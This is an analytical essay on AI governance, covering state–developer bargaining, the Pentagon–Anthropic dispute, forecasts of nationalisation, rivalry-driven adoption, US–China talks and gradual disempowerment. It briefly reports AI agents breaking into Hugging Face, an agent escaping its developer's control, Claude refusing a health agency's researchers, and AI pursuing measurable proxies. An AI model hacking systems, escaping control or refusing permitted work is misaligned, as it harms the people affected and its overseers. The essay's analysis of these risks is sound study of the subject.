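Appeals also require officials who know the rules well enough to recognise a wrong decision. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that officials lose this ability as institutions delegate more decisions to AI, so people may keep a formal right to contest decisions without being able to use it. Sahoo supports the argument only with a simulation, which can't show how quickly the ability would fade in a real agency. But the benefits office faces this danger because few of its remaining caseworkers remember the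 rules. Sahoo recommends reserving some important decisions for human deliberation even when AI would be faster. The office could have caseworkers decide some claims from scratch each week, without seeing the system's answer, but it would lose some of the savings it bought the system for.

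## How governments and AI developers come to depend on each other

Government agencies and armed forces want to use models from frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI, while those companies need the state's contracts, permits and goodwill. Who gives way in a dispute depends largely on how well each side could manage without the other. For example, a benefits office can refuse to pay when its AI supplier doubles the price if it has kept some caseworkers practised at doing the work themselves.

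### Five relations between a state and a developer

As a *regulator*, a state makes rules that bind a developer and punishes it for breaking them. As a *customer*, it buys the developer's services and can switch to another supplier. As a *partner with informal influence*, it gets what it wants through meetings, favours and warnings instead of legal orders. As an *owner or commander*, it decides what the developer builds and who may use it. As a *captured overseer*, it has a regulator's powers but uses them for the developer's benefit.

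| Relation | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Inspections, fines and ordered changes that the company may contest but carries out |
| Customer | Competing bids, negotiated terms, contracts that move to another supplier |
| Partner with informal influence | Joint announcements, and changes in the company's conduct that no law required |
| Owner or commander | Officials who appoint executives, approve training runs or choose the company's customers |
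| Captured overseer | Few penalties even after known failures, and rules that match the company's own drafts |

A government can have several relationships with a company at once, as when one ministry buys from it while another investigates it. Capture is the hardest relationship to identify, because a captured regulator imposes few penalties, but so does one that honestly prefers light rules. Better evidence comes from cases where the company's interest clearly conflicts with the public's, such as when fixing a known fault would delay a profitable release. An agency that repeatedly allows releases with such faults unfixed is probably captured.

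The European Union comes closest to being purely a regulator. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to change the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company paid such a fine or changed a model on the Commission's orders, that would be much better evidence of their relationship than the text of the law.

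The US federal government has mostly chosen to partner with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with these companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and ensures that problems are fixed.

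The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and that they also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If they meet these deadlines, the government will have used informal influence to get changes that anyone can check. The administration has announced no penalty for missing them.

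No Western government directly controls a frontier AI developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the United States took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence, and proposes seven safety features for such a project.

### What each side could get elsewhere

In economics, a party's outside option is the best thing it can do if negotiations fail. Suppose a developer's service is worth 100 to a state, and the state's outside option is a rival service worth 70. The developer can charge up to 30 more than its rival before the state does better by switching. If the rival falls behind and its service is worth only 20, the developer can charge up to 80 more, even though its own service hasn't improved.

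A government can also make its own alternatives less attractive. An agency that has rewritten its procedures around one model would have to retrain staff and repeat its security tests before it could use a rival developer's model, so even an equally good one would be worth less to it, at least for the first year or two.

A developer may ask for conditions instead of money. Suppose it forbids some uses of its model, which reduces the model's value to a state from 100 to 60. At equal prices, the state will switch to an alternative worth 70, but it will accept the ban if its alternative is worth only 20.

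The developer has an outside option too, because it could use the chips that serve the state to serve private customers. If the rival, whose service is worth 70, charges 10, the developer can ask for at most 40. If private customers would pay 35 for the same computing power, the developer and the state will settle on a price between 35 and 40. Suppose the state then threatens to impose a loss of 25 on the developer if the talks fail. If the developer believes the threat, it will accept any price above 10, because refusing would leave it with 35 minus 25.

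Governments can make such threats because they can pass laws, cancel contracts, delay permits for data centres and power lines, control the supply of chips, and restrict exports. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* notes that an American president can change export controls and invoke emergency economic powers without a vote in Congress, whereas nationalisation would need one. The emergency powers could stop a company from moving its money or its models abroad, even if it left its chips behind. They require an unusual threat from outside the country, but the essay argues that losing frontier AI to foreign control would probably count.

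Some of these threats would also hurt the state. If a government refuses to let a developer build a data centre, it will have less computing power to rent from that developer later. Developers therefore have reason to doubt a threat when the government urgently wants the service.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

All these bargaining moves appeared in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans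 and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked the model to do.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that commanders cannot plan with confidence if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

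On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that he had many other vendors. He gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally gives to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that the first threat implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. The threats were still compatible as bargaining moves, because both made refusal worse for Anthropic.

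Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The ban on contractors threatened far more than the contract's maximum value of $200 million. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company could easily survive losing the contract. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. That is about 400 times the most the contract could have paid.

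How quickly agencies dropped Claude is a rough measure of how much they depended on it. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of the order and the Treasury removed it within a week, but the military got six months. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, adds that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Hegseth's other vendors could probably replace Claude for office work, but not yet in systems already in use in a war.

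The government also kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator Emil Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here". In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model particularly good at finding security flaws in software. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it, and the White House budget office prepared rules so that other agencies could use it. The government could replace a general assistant, but it apparently saw no equally good substitute for Mythos.

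### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. In August 2026, the California court struck down the designation made under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism of the government. The judge added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

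On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

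The appeals court accepted that Claude might refuse to work during an operation and that people could die as a result, partly on the evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at a health agency. The California court had given that incident little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem. It is harder to dismiss the appeals court's broader point that a developer's choices in training still affect how a model behaves, even if the developer can't access the model after delivery. A state that buys the model therefore depends on those choices, whatever the contract permits.

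On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but the California injunction blocks the wider ban.

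If the ruling stands, it will give the government more power over every developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that a power usually associated with hostile suppliers could now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's aims. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Some may accept any terms, while others may stay out of defence work, which would leave the Pentagon with worse alternatives.

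### Aschenbrenner's case for a government takeover

Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic made an older prediction look less far-fetched. In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to build superintelligence. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the US government will be running the development of frontier AI by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a description of what will happen, though he also thinks it necessary. His argument has six steps:

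1. AI will improve so fast that, by about 2027, it will do much of the work of software engineers and other office staff. Superintelligence will follow by about 2030.
2. Superintelligence will decide wars, and even a lead of a few months could be enough.
3. Frightening demonstrations, such as AI that hacks critical systems, will convince officials of this.
4. Private companies cannot keep their models safe from foreign spies, and no democracy will leave such a weapon under the command of a chief executive.
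5. Ordinary regulation is too slow for a situation that changes every week.
6. The government will therefore take charge, in one form or another.

He compares this with the atomic bomb. An official committee began work on uranium after Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but it gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. The full effort started in December 1941. He also points to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress found trillions of dollars within weeks of officials dismissing the danger. These cases support his claim that governments can move suddenly after long neglect, but they are weaker support for the form he expects, which involves merging rival AI companies. Congress mostly paid people and companies during the pandemic, which made few enemies, whereas a merger would take something away from some of the richest investors in the world.

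The events of 2026 fit Aschenbrenner's third step fairly well. In July, many AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the White House took up AI safety within months. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a new body on AI, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. Aschenbrenner would expect someone like an intelligence chief in that post.

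His last step has little support so far. After the July incident, the government asked companies to police themselves. When a developer refused the military's terms, the Pentagon expelled it instead of taking it over, and the developer then sold shares to the public. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that scores his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls do not match the security response he predicted.

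The forecast has not failed yet, because he allows until 2028, but he leaves open what would count as success. He says the state need not own anything and that the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin. If an ordinary defence contract were enough, the prediction would have come true in July 2025. A fair test would be whether the leading companies merge into one national effort with their core researchers at a secure site, as he describes elsewhere in the chapter.

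### Soft nationalisation

A government might get what it wants from developers without taking them over. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, wrote partly in reply to Aschenbrenner. They share his view that national security will draw the state in, but expect it to tighten control gradually through many separate measures:

1. Private American companies lead the development of AI.
2. Advanced AI will affect military power and national security.
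3. The US government puts great weight on staying ahead of its rivals in both technology and arms.
4. It will therefore seek more control over the companies.
5. Full nationalisation would be very expensive, would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and might slow the research that the government wants.
6. Smaller measures can meet nearly all its security needs, so it will use those and keep full nationalisation as a last resort.

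They list thirteen sets of measures, each running from mild to severe. Oversight, for example, starts with monitoring and ends with government staff stationed permanently inside a company, as nuclear regulators already are at power plants. Control over computing power starts with reporting and ends with state ownership of the main data centres. In one of their scenarios, a company discovers in 2035 how to make extremely dangerous viruses with AI, and the government buys it outright. They expect a takeover only when milder measures clearly fail.

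The fifth premise has become better supported since 2024, because the companies have become larger and more valuable. The sixth is less certain, because tools such as monitoring work only if officials understand what they see, and federal agencies have lost many of the people who might understand it.

One reader objected that most industries have regulations and government contracts without anyone calling them nationalised. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term does not suit every lever on their list. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* likewise warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. The model is also too easy to confirm if each new rule counts as a small step towards nationalisation, since almost any active government would fit it. To be useful, the model has to predict that the steps add up, giving officials a growing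 say over what developers train, whom they employ and whom they serve.

The evidence from 2026 for that version is mixed. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, has since opened an investigation that Baker Botts expects to compel executives to testify. But Crowell & Moring read the September accord as a move towards lighter regulation. The thirteen levers do not include the one the Pentagon used most forcefully, which was to exclude a developer and threaten its other customers. Cheng and Katzke mostly imagined a state that draws developers closer, and overlooked how much pressure it can apply by excluding one.

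Even so, their model describes 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's, because the government took several limited measures and bought no company. Its next steps may become clearer in early February 2027, when the Super Intelligence Force has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

### Whether developers keep the upper hand

The opposite prediction is that developers will set the terms. It rests on the assumption that only a handful of companies can build frontier models and that no government could build its own in time. Officials also need the developer's help to judge what a model can do, and each year of integration makes it harder to stop using the developer's models. A government that wants frontier models then has to accept the developer's conditions and oversee it leniently.

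Dependence can produce capture without bribes or lobbying. Suppose a model worth 100 to the state turns out to have a fault that harms the public by 50. Leaving prices aside, a state with an alternative worth 70 loses 30 by switching, which is less than the harm, so it withdraws the model. If the alternative is worth only 20, the state loses 80 by switching, and an honest official may leave the faulty model in service, which looks like favouritism to an outsider.

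Lack of information makes this worse. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to stay on good terms with it. A committee of the company's own board reviews the reports, and none of the accord's four layers requires that the state see the results. Evaluators who work inside a company could learn more than an auditor who visits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. But these evaluators are in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors, whose inspections are required by law, because a company that invites evaluators can also restrict what they see or ask them to leave.

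All this makes capture possible but doesn't show that it has happened. The trade commission's investigation is evidence against it, and a captured government would hardly have tried to cut a leading developer off from every military contractor. Anthropic plainly did not dictate terms to the Pentagon. It claims that its exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed the figure.

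Anthropic's weakness came from competition. Within hours of its break with the Pentagon, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Any single developer has to reckon with rivals that will accept terms it refuses. The industry as a whole is in a much stronger position, because a state that quarrels with all the developers at once would have to do without frontier AI. This may help explain why the administration could punish Anthropic in February and then ask six companies, including Anthropic, to police themselves in September. Anthropic's representatives met administration officials on 3 December, two weeks after Michael had said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

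The balance would change if one developer pulled far ahead. Hegseth could point to other vendors because several companies sold models of roughly similar quality. To get Mythos, the government went back to a company it had banned, even though the model was better mainly at one kind of work. A developer with a similar lead in most kinds of work could insist on restrictions that the Pentagon rejected in 2026. That lead would also give the government its strongest reason yet to take the company over, so the argument for developers' power and Aschenbrenner's argument both start with one developer pulling far ahead.

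Most states have no frontier AI developer within their borders to take over. They can ban a model or refuse to buy it, and a ban in a market as large as the EU can be expensive for the company. But the Australian or Kenyan government cannot command a company in California, and a US export rule could cut off its ministries' access to a model regardless of their contracts.

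## Whether rivalry between states forces adoption

Governments often justify adopting AI quickly by pointing to a foreign rival. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. The argument behind such remarks runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI gives a state that uses it a decisive advantage over states that don't.
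2. Rival states will adopt it as soon as they can.
3. A state that adopts late cannot make up the lost ground.
4. Every major state must therefore adopt quickly, whatever the risk.

Firms reason in a similar way about competitors, but a state that loses may lose its independence as well as its customers.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption, that coming late costs more than rushing. Suppose two rival states can each put an AI system into military service now or spend a year testing it first. The invented numbers below show how well one of them does, before counting any accidents:

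| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 3 | 0 |
| State rushes | 4 | 2 |

A state does better by rushing whatever its rival does, as proponents of the argument claim. Now suppose that rushing also lowers the state's payoff by *h*, the harm it can expect from its own untested system. If *h* is below 1, the state still does better by rushing. If *h* is between 1 and 2, it does best by copying its rival, so two states that trust each other can both wait. If *h* is above 2, the state should wait even if its rival rushes.

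The claim that a state must adopt AI "whatever the risk" is more plausible if coming second is a disaster. If waiting while the rival rushes is worth −10 instead of 0, the state should rush too as long as *h* is below 12. The argument therefore depends on how large the advantage of coming first is, how soon it appears and whether the rival can get it.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, denies that the advantage goes to the country that invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues against the "leading sector" view, which holds that countries rise by dominating the newest industries. His own explanation starts from general-purpose technologies:

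1. People have to adapt such a technology to each sector that uses it.
2. Adapting it takes large numbers of ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant scientists.
3. Countries that train these engineers widely spread the technology faster. Ding calls the schools and courses that do this "skill infrastructure".
4. After a delay that can last decades, productivity rises across the economy, and the country overtakes its rivals.

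In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every branch of industry.

Japan is a harder test because it seemed to be doing everything right. Its firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and by the early 1990s its output per person had reached about 85% of the American level and its total output about 71%. The leading-sector view implied that Japan would overtake the United States, but it never did. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, helped by universities that taught computer science as a separate subject, and American productivity boomed in the 1990s. In Japan, computers did too little to change service industries, which employ most workers in rich countries.

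*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews of the book and Ding's reply. One reviewer, David Kang, thinks Japan's population was too small for it to catch up, and that it then failed to reform its economy, which grew by only about 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together, and that Japan's total output came closer to that of the United States than China's is now, at about 65% of the US level. This answers Kang's point about population better than his point about reform. A government that avoids reform may slow both the spread of computers and economic growth, in which case slow diffusion would be partly a symptom of the failure to reform.

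If Ding is right about AI, a state that delays a system by a year for testing loses little in a contest that lasts decades. It might even gain, since a serious accident could put people off using AI for longer than the tests would have taken. His theory still gives governments a strong reason to spread AI widely, because it implies that a country where AI spreads slowly will fall behind its rivals.

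### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it ranks much higher at producing new technology than at spreading it. Ding supports this in *China's AI Implementation Gap* with figures on earlier digital technology. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018, over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. Large state-owned firms in China hesitated to use cloud services because they worried about data security. China also had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and a government ministry estimated that it needed 5 million more.

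Most of these figures are old, and they measure conditions that should help AI spread, not how widely it has spread. China's government has also changed its priorities since its 2017 national AI plan, which concentrated on leading the world in innovation by 2030. In August 2025, the State Council published its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. Its targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices are a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Local officials who must meet such targets have a reason to count every trial as a success. Victor Seow, the historian among Ding's reviewers, warns that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy, and that people tend to overstate their success.

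China would have good reasons to spread AI even without an American rival. According to Ding, China's total factor productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. The Communist Party's claim to rule rests partly on economic growth, so its leaders badly need a new source of productivity. Their adoption policy therefore fits the premise that rivals will adopt AI, but it is weak evidence that rivalry causes the adoption.

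Ding concluded in 2024 that the United States was in a better position to spread AI. The country's low rank in Microsoft's usage figures doesn't refute him, because his theory is about productivity across the economy, not the number of users. But the United Arab Emirates illustrates a limit on the theory, because a small country can rank first in AI use without becoming a great power.

### Whether AI will spread like electricity

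Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University, objects that the theory helps only if someone can recognise a general-purpose technology in advance. If green energy turns out to matter more than AI, governments will have trained the wrong engineers. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many fields of technology mention an invention in their patents. In his essay on China, he cites a study of job advertisements in which machine learning looked more like a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain did. This evidence is reasonable, and AI has since spread into many more kinds of work.

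Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. He says few leaders will spend money on training that brings benefits only decades later, and any new technology creates losers who may resist it. Ding accepts part of this, saying that the benefits of spreading a technology are thinly distributed, while a policy that favours one industry creates a smaller group of winners. He suggests that decentralised countries may adapt their training more easily.

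A more serious difficulty for Ding's theory is that AI may be able to spread itself. In their review, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because its "self-replication" could drive diffusion. Ding's reply does not address this. His theory depends on engineers being scarce. If AI agents can do most of the adapting, a country with excellent models and few engineers could catch up with one that spent decades training them.

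An early lead in models might also compound. Suppose an economy's gain from AI is the share of work done with AI multiplied by the gain in output per hour of that work. Country A's models raise output per hour by 40%, but it uses them for only 10% of its work, so it gains 4%. Country B's models raise output per hour by only 25%, but it uses them for 30% of its work, so it gains 7.5%. B gains more because it uses AI more widely, as Ding predicts. But if A's models speed up AI research until they double output per hour, and B's models don't improve, A gains 10% and overtakes B without using AI for any more of its work.

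Ding also explains economic power, which armies draw on over many years. A state would need one capability and a few hundred trained people to disable its rival's air defences with AI, and the number of its firms using cloud computing would hardly matter. The argument that rivalry forces adoption is strongest for capabilities like this, if they exist, and much weaker for AI in factories and offices.

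### Which armed forces can adopt

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives reasons to doubt that every rival will adopt. According to the adoption-capacity theory in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), whether an armed force takes up an innovation depends on the financial cost and on how much the force must reorganise. The cost is lower if civilian customers already pay to develop the technology. Reorganising is easier for forces that experiment a lot, define their purpose broadly and have fewer long-established habits.

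Aircraft carriers were expensive and required a navy to reorganise. Britain pioneered them during the First World War, but its admirals kept treating aircraft largely as support for battleships, and the air force controlled naval aviation for most of the next two decades. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as their main striking force. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive, but air forces could at first drop them from bombers much like those they already flew. A lack of money or scientific skill therefore did more than military habits to limit which states acquired them.

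Horowitz also points out that instead of adopting an innovation, a state can ally with another state that has it, look for a cheaper way to counter it, or stay out of the contest. Rivalry therefore doesn't force most countries to adopt, though it may force the two or three largest.

Adoption-capacity theory makes different predictions for AI office software and AI weapons. Chatbots are cheap to use because private companies have paid to develop them, and staff can write reports with them without any change to the chain of command. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives about three million military, civilian and contract staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Other armed forces can buy similar tools, so the theory predicts that these tools will spread quickly and give no one a lasting advantage.

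Autonomous weapons need more money and far more reorganisation. For the financial year that ended in September 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a huge sum for most countries but little more than 1% of the American defence request of about $1 trillion. Whether the money changes how the forces fight depends on who controls the new systems, what officers learn and who gets promoted.

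Frudd reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. A separate command could give drone specialists their own budget and career path, which Britain's naval pilots lacked between the world wars. It could also let the rest of the forces carry on as before. The plan would count as integration only once the command exists and units train differently because of it.

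In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy. He warns that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules set out which decisions people must make. Rivalry would then weaken human review even if no government decided to abandon it. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would protect human judgement and skills in the American forces, but Congress has not passed them.

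### Whether rivals can hold back

Governments sometimes accept slower adoption for the sake of another goal, as the Chinese government did for political control even though it knew it was competing with the United States. In April 2023, Chinese regulators proposed that developers of language models verify their training data, which is extremely hard when the data come from all over the internet. The regulators later relaxed some of these rules, but Ding thinks China's controls on political content may still hinder the spread of AI.

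Rival governments can also agree to limit their use of AI. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). This was about the easiest such agreement to make, because *h* in the table above was enormous, since an error could start a nuclear war, and neither side gained much by letting a machine decide.

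The 2026 talks cover much more. China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to the United States that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls the "AI Dialogue", but their statements otherwise say almost the same thing, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

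According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the talks, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release. This could help if each state is willing to wait as long as it believes the other will too. Knowing how a rival tests its models makes cheating easier to notice, though it doesn't prove that the rival will finish the tests.

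Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included these commitments. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and mentioned no limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

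Even a written version would need to define involvement. One officer could approve a whole operation and leave thousands of strikes to software, or a person might have to confirm every target. Both arrangements would involve a human in the decision, just as the benefits office's official can sign 800 refusals a day. A rival would find it very hard to check from outside which arrangement an army was using.

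Since September, the talks have produced a spoken understanding and plans for further exchanges. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that both governments confirmed another round for 27 November, but no outcome had been widely reported by early December. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and probably assign technical staff.

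Neither country has given up a capability, and the competition has continued alongside the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rivalry argument also leaves out export controls, which a state can use to try to slow its rival instead of speeding itself up. These controls may also make the rival more anxious about falling behind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the US to believe it can catch up.

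Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong in early December also treated safety and the speed of development as separate issues. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that they rejected American executives' calls to slow AI development but favoured working with the United States on safety. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Triolo says the channel needs such reports. A government can require them without slowing its own adoption much.

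Rival governments will find a channel for warning each other about AI accidents hardest to use when they most need it. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital network in the other, a prompt warning could stop the victim from treating the accident as an attack. But the warning would also reveal to a rival what the agent can do and that its developer lost control of it.

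## Whether institutions will still serve people they no longer need

Governments racing a rival to adopt AI still need their citizens to pay taxes on their wages, serve in the army and run the ministries. That need gives people some protection, even in countries where they can't vote. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could take this protection away. Gradual disempowerment is their term for people losing their influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power.

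### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Their argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. This is partly because people use explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. It is also because of *implicit alignment*, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes or consent.
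3. AI will become able to replace people in paid work, in administration and in making culture.
4. Competition rewards replacement. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better and more cheaply loses customers, and a state loses ground to its rivals.
5. As institutions come to need people less, implicit alignment fades and the explicit controls weaken too.
6. Losses in one domain speed up losses in the others.
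7. Humanity could therefore lose its influence permanently, even if every step seemed sensible to the people who took it.

The explicit controls weaken for different reasons. Shoppers influence firms by spending money, so people who lose their wages lose most of that influence. People can still vote, but their votes have an effect only if they can understand what the government is doing and if officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result.

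Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. In the past, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children tended to shrink, leaving fewer people who held those beliefs. If AI runs the farms and factories, a society can prosper whatever its people believe, so harmful beliefs no longer die out this way. AI systems would also write much of what people read and hear, including arguments for giving AI more authority.

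To see how losses could spread, suppose a firm replaces most of its staff with AI. Its profits rise, and it spends some of them lobbying for looser rules. The treasury now collects less tax from the former staff and more from the firm, which gives ministers another reason to loosen the rules. Other firms can then replace their staff sooner.

In his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like", the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar slow loss of control, in which AI systems pursue what people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people want, such as safety. That scenario requires a flaw in the AI's goals. Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose control even if each system does what its developer wants, because of what institutions reward. If they are right, training AI models better won't be enough to prevent it.

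### What a state needs from its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues examine three things that citizens contribute to a state: tax revenue, security and the work of the legal system.

Most governments rely heavily on taxes from their citizens. If AI does much of the work and produces many of the inventions, it will also generate much of the revenue, and governments will have less reason to invest in their people's skills. The 2026 paper *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes an early form of this problem, in which employers who replace workers with AI stop paying payroll tax on those workers' wages. Payroll taxes generally fund programmes such as pensions and healthcare, so revenue falls just as more people need help. As one remedy, the paper considers taxing companies' use of AI, which would also make replacing people slightly more expensive.

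Such a tax could fix the budget, but it would not make the state need its citizens again. A government that relied on it for revenue would want AI companies to grow, just as governments now want people to have jobs.

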